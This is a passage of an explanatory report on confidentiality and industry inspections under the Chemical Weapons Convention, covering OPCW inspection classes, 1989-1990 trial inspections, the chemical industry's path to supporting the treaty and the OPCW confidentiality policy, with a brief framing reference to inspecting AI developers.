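# Confidentiality and Industry Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Their Use as a Model for Inspecting AI Developers

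## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the inspection of chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an international treaty that bans chemical weapons and opens ordinary chemical factories to international inspectors. It entered into force on 29 April 1997. According to *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, a dispatch from the Russian state news agency TASS, it had 193 member countries, called States Parties, in November 2026. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, implements the treaty. A Director-General leads its staff, the Technical Secretariat, which includes the inspectors.

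Many of the inspected chemical plants belong to companies with trade secrets, so the treaty's Confidentiality Annex sets out duties to protect what inspectors learn. Inspections of AI developers would raise the same problem, which chemical inspectors have dealt with for nearly three decades.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Under Article I, each State Party promises never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or help anyone else do so, and to destroy any it has. Defining a chemical weapon is harder, because a fixed list of forbidden substances would miss new poisons and outlaw chemicals that industry needs. Phosgene, a gas that armies used in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics.

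Under the definition in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the official text, whether a chemical is a weapon depends on its intended purpose. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (reactants used at any stage of making them) are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only while the types and quantities fit those purposes. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, law enforcement, and military uses that do not rely on a chemical's toxicity.

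Inspectors cannot observe intent, but they can measure tanks, count drums and read ledgers. Industry inspections therefore rely on the second half of the definition and check whether a plant holds the kinds and amounts of chemicals that its stated business would need.

One case shows how broad the definition is. In February 2026 France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced their conclusion that the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. Chemists had once studied it as a painkiller but dropped it because a lethal dose was too close to a useful one. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General summarised his reply that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whatever its origin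 or method of production.

Manufacturers of inks and dyes use thiodiglycol, which is also a precursor of sulfur mustard, the blistering agent better known as mustard gas. A hypothetical plant that makes 52 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year and sells all of it to ink and dye makers is operating legally. Someone else could use the same 52 tonnes to start a weapons programme, and the chemical would be identical in both cases.

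### From the company to The Hague

The Convention binds countries, and a company does not deal directly with the OPCW on its own behalf. Each State Party has a National Authority, an office that deals with both the OPCW and the country's companies. Information passes from companies through this office to the OPCW as a declaration, a report on chemical plants and their activities. In OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), the Technical Secretariat cites paragraph 8 of Article VI, which requires every State Party to make such declarations each year.

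Companies' duty to report comes from national law. In Britain, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 requires companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals to supply information and admit inspectors. The UK National Authority (UKNA), which sits in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, collects data from about 350 organisations a year, according to its *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). In the United States, the State Department is the National Authority, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leads inspections at most private sites.

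The OPCW also gives notice of an inspection through the National Authority, whose officials then telephone the plant, meet the inspectors at the airport and stay with them throughout the visit. The manager of the thiodiglycol plant would therefore meet the inspectors only with officials from the manager's own government present.

One weakness of this arrangement is that inspectors choose routine visits from the sites that governments have declared. In its status report on declarations, the OPCW (2025) counted 88 States Parties that had declared relevant facilities or activities for 2023. Only 68 of them, or 77 per cent, had met the deadline.

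### Which plants are liable, and what inspectors check

The Convention ranks its listed chemicals in three schedules, roughly by the danger they pose and the extent of their commercial use. A fourth category covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in quantity. The OPCW calls these plants other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), and U.S. regulations call the chemicals unscheduled discrete organic chemicals (UDOCs). These plants matter because their versatile equipment could, with some changes, make toxic chemicals.

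Each class has its own inspection trigger, notice period and limit on how long inspectors may stay. The figures below come from UKNA's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for British firms, and its American counterpart, BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, except for the notice periods, which come from the British guide.

| Class | What it covers | Yearly amount above which a site is liable | Minimum notice | Longest stay |
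|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with a history as weapons and little or no civilian use | Any declared production facility (United States: 100 grams) | 24 hours | No fixed limit |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial use | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | Former weapons and precursors that industry uses in bulk | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
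| OCPF | Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The lowest of the three Schedule 2 thresholds, 10 kilograms, applies to BZ, an incapacitating agent. The threshold is one tonne for the other toxic chemicals in part A of the schedule, PFIB and Amiton, and 10 tonnes for the precursors in part B. The same three numbers appear in the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) copy of the Convention's Verification Annex, which holds the detailed inspection rules. Thiodiglycol is in part B, so the invented plant's 52 tonnes a year is more than five times the threshold.

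Whether a site is liable to inspection also depends on what the company does with the chemical. A Schedule 2 site is liable if it produced, processed or consumed more than the limit in any of the previous three calendar years, or expects to do so in the next. Under the Convention, "processing" covers physical steps such as blending, and "consumption" means converting the chemical into another one by reaction. An ink maker that buys 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol from the invented plant and blends it into a product is therefore processing a Schedule 2 chemical above the limit, and can expect to be inspected too. For Schedule 3 and the OCPF class, only production counts, so a factory could buy 500 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and use it all without becoming liable.

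The British guide sets a further trigger for the fourth class at more than 200 tonnes of a single organic chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. Of the classic agents, mustard gas contains sulphur, and the nerve agent sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine.

Many plants must file declarations but never become liable to inspection. India's National Authority, the NACWC, says the inspection thresholds are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. By that rule, the ink maker would have to start declaring its thiodiglycol at about one tonne a year.

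Inspections are narrower at lower-risk facilities. At a Schedule 1 facility, inspectors verify that the site makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that the quantities match its declaration and fit the declared purpose, and that none of the chemicals have gone elsewhere. They also assess how much risk the facility poses to the Convention. At a Schedule 2 site, they check that three years of records match the declared production, processing and consumption. They also look for signs that material has gone to a prohibited use, and for Schedule 1 chemicals that should not be there. At Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, they mainly check whether the plant's activities match its declaration for the previous year and whether anyone is making a Schedule 1 chemical.

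Inspections of declared commercial sites in all three lower classes aim to establish that Schedule 1 chemicals are absent, and especially that they are not being produced. Absence is hard to prove in the 24 hours that inspectors have at an OCPF plant. They also know little about the plant's processes when they arrive, because declarations leave those out. After the checks, they have up to another 24 hours to write their preliminary report. The treaty lets them work around the clock, but according to UKNA they keep to the site's normal hours as far as they can.

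### How many inspections take place

In 2025, the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 States Parties. Of these, 130 were at other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), 49 at Schedule 2 sites, 11 at Schedule 1 facilities and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. Almost two thirds of the inspections were therefore at OCPFs, the class of plant with the least dangerous chemicals.

The OPCW (2025) approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in its budget decision of November 2025. In its statement to the conference that took the decision, *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), India described 241 inspections a year as the established practice before the COVID-19 pandemic and urged the Secretariat to reach that number again.

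It is uncertain whether the OPCW will complete the inspections planned for 2026. In March 2026 the Director-General warned the Executive Council, the OPCW's smaller governing body, that worsening security, rising travel costs and operational restrictions in several countries might make the plan unfeasible. Still, his figures imply that the OPCW had completed 45 inspections, about a fifth of the plan, by his speech on 10 March, about a fifth of the way through the year. The 2027 figure was also open to revision, since changes to that year's budget were on the agenda when the States Parties met in November 2026.

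Inspectors rarely visit any one plant. The OPCW selects sites with an algorithm that weighs the risk suggested by a site's declaration and the time since its last inspection. In British experience, inspectors visit a Schedule 2 site every three to four years and a Schedule 1 site every two to three. UKNA gives no estimate for the other two classes because too many factors affect the selection. If the thiodiglycol plant were in Britain, it might be inspected two or three times a decade, and the staff who handled one inspection might well have left before the next.

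### Routine and challenge inspections

People who work with the Convention loosely call all of these visits routine inspections. The inspections do not require suspicion of wrongdoing. A plant comes up for inspection because of its class and tonnage, and the inspectors compare what they find with what the government declared.

A State Party that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection of any plant site in the accused country, declared or not. The inspection comes with 12 hours' notice and can last up to 84 hours, with a larger team working day and night. Challenge inspections address a weakness in the declaration system, since a government hiding a weapons plant would be unlikely to declare it.

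No State Party has ever requested or received a challenge inspection, according to UKNA. Its guide is undated but names a department that the British government created in 2023, so the statement probably dates from that year or later. The Director-General reported no request in his survey of open disputes in March 2026. He said the parties had held talks about alleged chemical weapons use in Sudan under Article IX, which also provides for challenge inspections, and that he had received no "sufficiently substantiated request" for further activity. Britain and some other countries have rehearsed challenge inspections with the OPCW.

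All practical experience of inspecting companies therefore comes from routine inspections, at sites that governments declared and with days of warning. Nobody knows how well a company's secrets would be protected in an adversarial inspection at 12 hours' notice, because none has taken place outside an exercise.

### What the inspectors need and what the company hides

Even a friendly inspection asks a lot of a firm. The central task at a Schedule 2 site is a mass balance, an account in which everything that came in must equal everything that went out or stayed:

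opening stock + production + purchases = sales + use on site + waste and losses + closing stock

Suppose the invented plant began the year with 6 tonnes of thiodiglycol, made 52 and bought none. It must account for 58 tonnes. If it sold 50, lost 1 to waste and has 7 in its tanks, the books balance. If the delivery notes show only 47 tonnes of sales, 3 tonnes are unaccounted for, and the inspectors need an explanation.

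Each term in that sum is based on documents that the company would rather keep private. The sales figure comes from invoices, which name the customers and usually give the prices. UKNA advises Schedule 2 firms to also have their raw material purchases, process flow diagrams and standard operating procedures ready. A competitor could work out the plant's yield from the raw material purchases and the output figure, and the diagrams and procedures would largely explain how the plant achieves it.

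The search for Schedule 1 chemicals also takes inspectors into places that have nothing to do with thiodiglycol. They typically ask to see laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment, workshops, disused buildings and pilot plants, which are small units where a firm tests a process before building it at full scale. A pilot plant may hold a product that the company hopes to launch in two years. The inspectors are technically trained and come from other countries, some of which have chemical industries that compete with the host country's.

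The company cannot protect its secrets by refusing access. If missing records or blocked access prevent the inspectors from completing the material balance or ruling out Schedule 1 production, they can record an "uncertainty", a rare finding that other governments would take as a sign that the whole country is out of compliance. In Britain the firm could also face prosecution. But the Convention entitles inspectors only to what they need to check compliance, and companies that expected to lose their processes to rivals would have had good reason to oppose the treaty. The inspectors at the thiodiglycol plant therefore have to find out where 58 tonnes went, preferably without learning how the plant makes the chemical so cheaply.

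## How the chemical industry came to accept inspection

U.S. chemical companies, some of which had made poison gas during the First World War, lobbied the Senate against the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Their lobbying helped to defeat it, and the United States did not ratify the Protocol until 1975. Yet by 1989 trade associations from the United States, Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia had promised to help governments achieve a complete ban on chemical weapons, even though the ban was likely to bring foreign inspectors into their members' plants.

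*The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the U.S. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, traces the American chemical industry's change of position to the Vietnam War. Public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could badly damage their image. In 1978 their main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), began to support a global ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made them, so they had no sales to lose. The association also wanted to help shape the treaty rather than accept a finished text it disliked, and it expected good publicity from supporting a ban and very bad publicity from opposing one.

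Some of this explanation comes from the industry itself, which would be unlikely to volunteer a less flattering motive. The congressional analysts took the point about shaping the treaty from an essay by Kyle Olson, who had been the CMA's spokesman in 1989. Still, the industry's conduct fits the account. In October 1987 the CMA's board formally committed the industry to work for the treaty, and executives from ten large companies began meeting U.S. officials regularly to discuss the open questions.

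### The Geneva talks and the Canberra conference

Governments had been negotiating the convention since the early 1970s at what became the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva where about 40 countries took part directly. Iraq's use of chemical weapons against Iran made the talks more urgent, and the end of the Cold War made agreement easier, but verification remained the main difficulty.

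*Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989), a newspaper report from Geneva, described the competing plans. In 1984 the United States had proposed that a new agency regularly inspect plants whose chemicals could be used in weapons, and that any country could demand unlimited challenge inspections of another's chemical plants. The Soviet Union accepted this in principle in 1987, but China, India and Brazil thought it too intrusive. West Germany suggested spot checks of plants drawn from a register of all chemical works, which diplomats feared could mean several thousand inspections a year. Britain suggested giving each country a limited number of challenge requests. The requesting country would have no one on the inspection team, which diplomats expected to reduce the risk of industrial espionage.

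Companies had disagreed about inspections too. In September 1989 the Australian government brought companies and the diplomats together at a conference in Canberra. According to Pearls and Irritations' *The Australia Group at 40*, the foreign minister, Gareth Evans, chaired the meeting to break the impasse in the negotiations. About 400 delegates came, and the companies represented accounted for about 95 per cent of world chemical production.

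The manufacturers jointly pledged to work with governments towards a global ban on chemical weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms* reported that American, European, Japanese and Australian companies had negotiated the pledge over several months, and that the last holdouts were developing countries that feared a ban would slow their economic growth. Industry representatives from Iran and Iraq, which had just fought an eight-year war in which both sides were accused of gas attacks, joined the pledge. Libya and Syria boycotted the conference.

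The pledge was easy to give because it committed companies to the aim of a ban but not to any particular inspection rules. A more practical result of the Canberra conference was a standing industry forum that met the negotiators in Geneva. Its members included the CMA, the national associations of Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain, and CEFIC, the federation of Europe's chemical industry associations. Will Carpenter, who chaired the CMA's working group on the treaty, said the industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what a technically sound treaty required.

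West Germany and Britain were proposing extra spot checks, known as ad hoc inspections. CEFIC asked that inspectors on these visits look only for the production of Schedule 1 chemicals, partly to protect confidential information. Greco (1991) reported in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that most Western governments wanted the inspections to cover Schedules 2 and 3 as well.

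In June 1991 the associations proposed opening many more plants to inspection, even though companies worried about their secrets. The draft at that time focused on plants that handled listed chemicals, most of them in Western countries. The associations wanted random inspections at every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their precursors, provided that the procedures protected legitimate business interests. Under this system, any one plant would seldom be inspected, and foreign competitors would share the burden. The negotiators widened the system, though less than the associations had asked. The U.S. government had at first favoured the idea but came to worry about exposing sensitive military sites, and some developing countries wanted to shield their young chemical industries.

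### Mock inspections at working plants

While the diplomats argued, governments tested the draft rules in real factories. In these national trial inspections, a country's own officials and experts took the place of international inspectors. Australia reported one as early as June 1986, according to the catalogue of the archive CBW Events. By March 1989 the United States, Sweden, Hungary, Italy, the Soviet Union and Brazil had recently held trials, and up to 15 other countries were planning them. Egypt's *Report on the national trial inspection* followed in January 1990.

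| Country | Date | Plant | What the trial tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | February 1989 | Akzo, Gallipolis Ferry, West Virginia: DMMP, a Schedule 2 chemical | Routine inspection |
| West Germany | February 1989 | Unnamed multi-purpose plant: a Schedule 2 intermediate | Routine inspection |
| France | March 1989 | Unnamed multi-purpose plant: a stand-in for a Schedule 2 chemical | Routine inspection |
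| Netherlands | Reported in 1989 | Unnamed complex with over 100 reactor vessels | Routine inspection of one process |
| United States | March 1990 | Alcolac, Baltimore, Maryland: thiodiglycol | Routine inspection |
| United States | September 1990 | Monsanto, Luling, Louisiana: a phosphorus herbicide | Challenge inspection with managed access |

The American trials began as a cooperative arrangement. Akzo volunteered its West Virginia plant under an agreement between the CMA and the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose officials spent three days there. The Baltimore plant made thiodiglycol, like the invented plant in the previous section. The United States (1990) submitted a 15-page report on the Baltimore trial to the negotiators.

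Reports that the Conference on Disarmament (1989) collected from three European governments show which secrets companies wanted to protect. The plant in the West German report made about 100 tonnes a year of its Schedule 2 chemical, in short runs between some 30 other products. Its managers divided their sensitive data into two groups. Inspectors could examine production quantities and supporting documents, but these stayed locked up at the plant. Inspectors could not see the reaction conditions (temperature, pressure, additives and reaction time), which determined how much product the plant obtained.

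The five inspectors still checked the declared quantities. They read purchase receipts with the suppliers' names covered, sales lists that showed destination countries but not customers, and the plant's operating diary with the process settings hidden. They concluded that the quantities were correct within the technical margin of error.

To look for Schedule 1 chemicals, the inspectors combined all their samples into one and had laboratories test it for phosphorus, arsenic, sulphur, chlorine and aromatic compounds (molecules containing a stable ring of atoms, usually carbon). Management had told them that none of the samples contained any of these, so a positive result would have been suspicious. The laboratories found nothing of concern and did not have to identify the plant's other products. The method worked only because the samples normally lacked these substances. At a factory that makes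 phosphorus herbicides, such as Monsanto's in Luling, phosphorus would be expected, so finding it would not suggest a Schedule 1 chemical.

The West German officials also warned against generalising from their success with paperwork. In a large company, purchase, storage and sales records are so interdependent that it is hard to falsify one without contradicting another. They did not think the same check would work at smaller firms or isolated production units.

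France tested whether inspectors could detect cheating when part of the records was hidden from them. For the test, managers at a chemical plant diverted a small amount of an intermediate chemical and left it out of the declaration. The three inspectors had sales and stock records with prices, suppliers and customers removed, and they found the diversion. The result suggests that inspectors can detect cheating even when some commercial details are withheld, but it was a single case, and the inspectors were helped by a long preparatory visit and several years of monthly production figures.

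The French precautions were strict. Inspectors signed a promise of secrecy and wrote in notebooks with numbered pages, which the plant collected each evening. They could send messages outside the plant only after a plant representative had checked them. A separate team of four monitors watched for interference by the inspectors, among other duties. Production never stopped, but supervisors spent the equivalent of three months of a plant manager's time preparing and hosting the exercise.

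The plant that Dutch officials considered used a Schedule 2 chemical in one reactor for a few days a year. They found that a small team could account for it by examining that reactor, its storage and its waste. But to establish that nobody was making Schedule 1 chemicals, inspectors would have to look at as much of the complex as they could, because other reactors might be equally or more suitable for making them. Searching for forbidden chemicals therefore threatens more trade secrets than checking declared ones.

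The American trial at Luling was the most direct test of espionage. Monsanto added one of its own chemical engineers, who did not know the plant, to the inspection team and told him to gather as much valuable information as he could. By looking around and reading plant records, he learned enough about the production process to save a competitor significant development time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this might be a worst case. The engineer had two and a half days to spy, with no inspection duties and looser supervision than the rest of the team. But he also worked alone and without prior knowledge, whereas a real spy could have arrived with a list of questions.

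### What changed in the draft treaty

The most visible change was a separate annex on confidentiality. France proposed it in a 1989 working paper to bring scattered provisions together, and the other negotiators accepted the idea. The organisers of the French trial that March referred to the proposal and treated "need to know" as the basis of confidentiality, meaning that inspectors receive only the information their task requires.

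Some of the protections used in the trials were not new. The West German officials worked from a September 1988 draft that already limited what inspectors could collect and provided for keeping sensitive documents at the plant. Their trial showed that these rules were workable. A classification system proposed in the 1991 draft included a category for information that must never leave the inspected site, a practice the West German and French plants had followed. Greco found the annex still fragmentary. It gave governments the right to designate information as confidential but did not mention requests from the companies that owned the information, and it said almost nothing about the duties of National Authorities.

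The companies strongly supported facility agreements, which fix in advance what inspectors may see at a particular site. Sweden proposed abandoning them because of their cost. The final treaty calls for an agreement at each Schedule 2 site unless the government and the OPCW agree to do without one, and makes agreements optional at Schedule 3 and other chemical plants.

Industry also won a rule that lets a company ask inspectors to analyse samples on site and test only for the presence or absence of chemicals the treaty covers. The West German plant had handled samples in much the same way. French inspectors had found that the plant's laboratory could not fit their samples into its schedule and recommended that the future agency have its own mobile laboratories.

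Managed access, the practice of covering or bypassing sensitive items during an inspection, owed much to military work. British officials tried a version of it in four trials at military sites and concluded that inspectors could do their work without learning secrets, even where nuclear weapons were stored. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that protecting national security information had been a much greater problem in the negotiations than protecting industry, although American negotiators often talked about industry. Chemical companies thus had powerful allies in the governments writing the treaty, which had their own secrets to protect.

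### The 1993 assessment of the espionage risk

By the time the treaty opened for signature in January 1993, Congress was asking how much risk remained. The House and Senate intelligence committees had requested the background paper from the Office of Technology Assessment, and the paper devoted a chapter to trade secrets.

Companies leave much valuable chemical knowledge unpatented. The basic methods for making most bulk chemicals are public, and a firm's advantage often lies in small improvements in yield, purity or cost that may be too modest to patent. Patenting an invention also reveals to rivals how it works, and some countries enforce patents poorly. Secrecy protects this knowledge only until a competitor discovers it, and a company may first learn of a theft when a cheaper copy of its product appears on the market. The paint ingredient maker Rohm and Haas spent more than five years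 investigating how an Australian competitor had duplicated its latex paint formula.

An inspector could pick up such knowledge without stealing a document. Container labels may reveal a supplier or the purity of a raw material, and instrument panels may show the exact temperature and pressure of a reaction. Residue from a valve could contain traces of another product made on the same equipment. The office considered small specialist firms the most vulnerable, because some depended on their mastery of a single type of reaction.

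In a 1992 survey of American companies, eight of the 11 chemical companies that replied said they had already faced attempts to steal proprietary information, 21 incidents in all. Six of these had cost the companies a combined $86.25 million. Current or former employees were involved in 37 per cent of the chemical cases and foreign firms or governments in 35 per cent. Only 246 of the 5,000 companies that received the questionnaire answered, and victims of theft were probably more likely to answer, so the figures are a poor guide to how common espionage was in the industry as a whole.

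The office mainly argued that a company seeking a rival's secret would almost certainly find it easier and cheaper to bribe or hire one of the rival's employees than to use an inspection. To get the secret through an inspection, the company would need a corrupt inspector who was assigned to the right plant, knew what to look for and could find it under escort. The analysts concluded that inspections might increase the threat of espionage only marginally, and that companies could manage it by preparing carefully, for example by covering equipment, planning the inspectors' route and training escorts.

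This argument is reasonable for deliberate spying by an outsider who can choose among methods. It applies less well to an inspector who happens to see something valuable and later sells it, or who talks too freely with colleagues. The analysts acknowledged both dangers. They also had no record of OPCW inspections to draw on, because none had yet taken place.

The CMA also worried about the paperwork its members would send to their own government. A study it had commissioned found that many chemical companies obtained competitors' regulatory filings under false pretences, through consultants and law firms. An engineer could combine individually harmless figures from such filings to work out how a plant operated. The association therefore wanted companies to report production in broad ranges instead of exact amounts. It also sought a stronger exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, which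 lets anyone, including foreigners, request U.S. government documents.

### Searches and the U.S. Constitution

American companies could also object on constitutional grounds. The Fourth Amendment protects people and companies against unreasonable searches, and a government search normally requires a warrant based on probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Routine inspections require no suspicion, so they lack probable cause. The Office of Technology Assessment expected nearly all companies to consent, but a few might refuse, and a lawsuit by even one could delay the treaty and embarrass the government.

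Legal scholars suggested two ways around the problem. The Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in industries heavily regulated for public safety, such as mining. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it required that the government have a substantial interest, that inspections without a warrant be necessary to the regulation, and that the law apply with certainty and regularity. But in a 1986 case brought by Dow Chemical, the Court had indicated that chemical firms kept some right to privacy. Edward Tanzman, a lawyer at Argonne National Laboratory, therefore proposed that U.S. officials regularly inspect declared plants so that international inspectors could rely on the same legal basis. That would have meant thousands of domestic inspections to justify far fewer international ones, and the industry would have strongly opposed it.

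The other proposal was an administrative warrant, which a judge can grant without evidence of a crime if inspectors chose the business under a neutral general plan. Officials already used such warrants for workplace safety inspections when an owner refused entry. Critics replied that the OPCW would choose plants partly by how easily someone could misuse them, which was not entirely neutral, and that its visits would be less regular than domestic ones. Supporters thought the courts would be more lenient with an international treaty.

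Challenge inspections were harder to fit into American law because they start from a suspicion. If a company refused entry, officials would need a criminal search warrant, which might require revealing secret intelligence. U.S. negotiators foresaw this and secured a clause that lets a country take its constitutional obligations into account. If a judge denied the warrant and the owner still refused, the United States would not be breaking the treaty. The clause does not cover most routine inspections, which therefore raised a more awkward legal question even though they seemed less threatening.

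The Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves, raised another problem. A plant manager who answered an inspector's questions might reveal a breach of some other law, such as a pollution law. Some scholars proposed letting prosecutors use inspectors' findings only in cases under the treaty itself, which would encourage honest companies to cooperate. Others objected that this would shelter lawbreakers. The congressional analysts concluded that the treaty could respect constitutional rights, but left the solutions to the US law that would implement it.

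### Why companies agreed

The CMA first supported a ban in 1978 and made that support formal policy in 1987, two years before France proposed the confidentiality annex, so the confidentiality rules cannot explain its initial support. Reputation is a better explanation, especially since the companies had stopped making chemical weapons and gave up nothing by opposing them. In the 1920s, when part of the industry had recently profited from poison gas, the industry opposed a ban.

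Companies did not have to accept any particular form of inspection to have a good reputation, though. The CMA could have endorsed the ban while resisting visits to its members' plants. Because it was involved in the drafting, it could attach terms to its support, and it won limits on sampling and kept facility agreements. One analyst of the ratification debate wrote that the industry thought the treaty tolerable "only if the inspection procedures are carefully developed and scrupulously honored". The confidentiality rules look more like a condition of the industry's support than the reason for it.

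The CMA's proposal of June 1991 suggests that companies were also thinking about their competitors. By then, nine months after the Luling trial, the association had good reason to know how much a skilled observer could learn in a plant, yet it asked for more plants to be subject to inspection. Inspecting mainly Western firms would have put them at a disadvantage. If that had mattered little to the CMA, it could more simply have asked for fewer inspections.

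The companies that negotiated were only part of the industry. In 1993 the CMA represented 180 companies with more than 90 per cent of U.S. production capacity, but the country had roughly 20,000 chemical plants. The new reports would add only a little to large firms' existing paperwork but would be a proportionately heavier burden for small firms, which also had more to lose from the theft of a single process. The CMA's acceptance is therefore weaker evidence that small firms accepted inspection.

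### Trade and the ratification debate

President Clinton sent the treaty to the U.S. Senate on 23 November 1993, according to *Senate Executive Report 104-33*. The Senate took more than three years to approve it, and the CMA planned to support it throughout. The Office of Technology Assessment expected chemical producers and the associations for makers of specialist organic chemicals, pesticides and medicines to fight over details in the domestic legislation. It did not expect the producers to oppose ratification openly, because the public strongly supported a ban.

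In June 1994 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, published *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Rebarber 1994), which called the treaty a bad deal for America. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined whether U.S. industry was ready for the treaty and whether companies should be compensated for losses. The Pentagon had estimated that preparing for an inspection could cost as much as $200,000 to $500,000 per facility, though congressional analysts suspected that it had overestimated the staff required and included some one-time expenses.

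To reassure companies, an official of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration promised a congressional committee that the department would minimise costs to industry and maximise protection of confidential information. In April 1997, the debate about business still largely concerned how many firms the rules would cover, many of them small or medium-sized, and how much they would have to report. Supporters argued that the OPCW had too little money and staff for many challenge inspections, so a single American plant was unlikely to face several.

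The treaty's limits on trade with non-members gave companies a more concrete reason to want ratification. Members may export Schedule 1 chemicals only to other members, and the same limit applies to Schedule 2 chemicals starting three years after the treaty took effect. The negotiators left open whether to add stricter controls on Schedule 3 chemicals after five years. These limits cost American exporters little as long as the United States was a member, because the likely non-members, such as Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea, were not important customers.

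Many American companies hoped to gain more from looser U.S. export controls. Since 1985, members of the Australia Group, a forum of chemical-exporting countries, had coordinated their national controls on chemicals that could be used in weapons. The United States added its own controls on equipment and technical data, which Dow Chemical complained made it harder to supply its foreign subsidiaries. The congressional analysts thought that relaxing these controls for countries that obeyed the treaty would give the industry a strong incentive to support it, but that relaxing them could take a decade. In November 1994 the Australia Group was still defending national export licensing as a way of fulfilling the treaty. Easier exports were therefore uncertain, and the CMA had begun supporting a ban seven years before the Australia Group existed.

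By early 1997, enough other countries had ratified the treaty for it to enter into force on 29 April, with or without the United States. If the Senate refused to approve it, firms in member countries would have to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with American companies three years after that date. This threat cannot explain the industry's support in 1978 or 1989, but it gave large exporters a strong reason to press for a vote before the deadline. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, according to FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*.

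## Deciding what is confidential and classifying it

On 16 May 1997, less than three weeks after the treaty entered into force, its members adopted the OPCW Policy on Confidentiality. It sets out detailed rules for applying the Confidentiality Annex, including how to decide what is confidential and how highly to classify it. The members amended the policy in 2005 and 2017. According to the OPCW (2017) decision, a task force had advised updating it to reflect established practice and advances in information technology.

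### Asking for the minimum

The Confidentiality Annex (formally the *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*) limits what the OPCW may collect, which reduces what could leak. The organisation may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work promptly and efficiently, and it must specify as precisely as possible what it wants to see. Inspectors may not record information they come across by chance that is unrelated to compliance. Their reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and they must take away as little confidential information as their work allows.

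How much information inspectors need depends on what they find. If the invented thiodiglycol plant's delivery notes match its declared sales, inspectors have no reason to look at prices. If the notes show less than the declared sales, they may need invoices for the missing tonnes, and the company will have to reveal more of its business than if it had kept better records.

Requiring little information in declarations can also lead to more inspections. According to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), a guide for National Authorities, declarations for OCPF sites contain so little that the Secretariat usually discovers a mistaken one only when inspectors arrive. For example, a firm that buys the active ingredients of a pesticide and only mixes them does not have to declare itself as a producer, but some firms have done so. Such errors account for a large share of unnecessary OCPF inspections.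 When governments volunteer the names of the chemicals a site makes, the Secretariat can sometimes spot the error from the declaration.

The policy text that the OPCW (2017) published after the last revision defines information very broadly. It covers documents, photographs and computer files, but also samples, dust, anything an inspector learns through the senses, and even false information. Residue on an inspector's overalls can therefore be a company secret, just as a drawing can.

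Some sensitive information is unrelated to the treaty, such as the recipe for a harmless new product in a pilot plant. The host government may refuse inspectors access to this information as long as it still demonstrates compliance. If inspectors learn the recipe by accident, or because the government chose to show it, they must not record it or pass it on.

### Two ways to make information confidential

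A State Party can make information about itself confidential by designating it as confidential when supplying it to the OPCW. The Annex does not require the State Party to show that disclosure would cause harm.

The Director-General can also declare information confidential, but only after judging that unauthorised disclosure "could reasonably be expected to cause damage" to the State Party concerned or to the mechanisms for implementing the treaty. The OPCW policy lists four factors that the Director-General must weigh. Two favour secrecy: the damage disclosure could do, and the advantage it could give to a particular person, country or company. The other two are the need for effective verification and the benefit of publishing general information so that people accept the treaty. Governments may consider the same factors but need not.

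The Annex mentions damage only to countries and to the treaty, but the policy adds damage to "a commercial firm". A Director-General who follows the policy therefore has to consider a company's losses even though companies are not parties to the treaty.

A government cannot use a confidential mark to hide a violation or to avoid demonstrating compliance. If the thiodiglycol plant's sales ledger were the only way to account for what it made, marking it confidential would not entitle the government to withhold it from the inspectors.

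### Three levels of sensitivity

The policy has three levels of sensitivity for confidential information, each with its own test and list of examples. The table gives some of the examples.

| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Would be prejudicial to the treaty's effectiveness or credibility, or to the interests of a country, company or citizen | General reports on verification results; routine confidential correspondence; less sensitive internal working papers |
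| OPCW Protected | May cause substantial damage to the treaty's effectiveness or credibility, or to those interests | Unpublished technical information about production processes; general information on sales and costs; inspection plans and reports; facility agreements |
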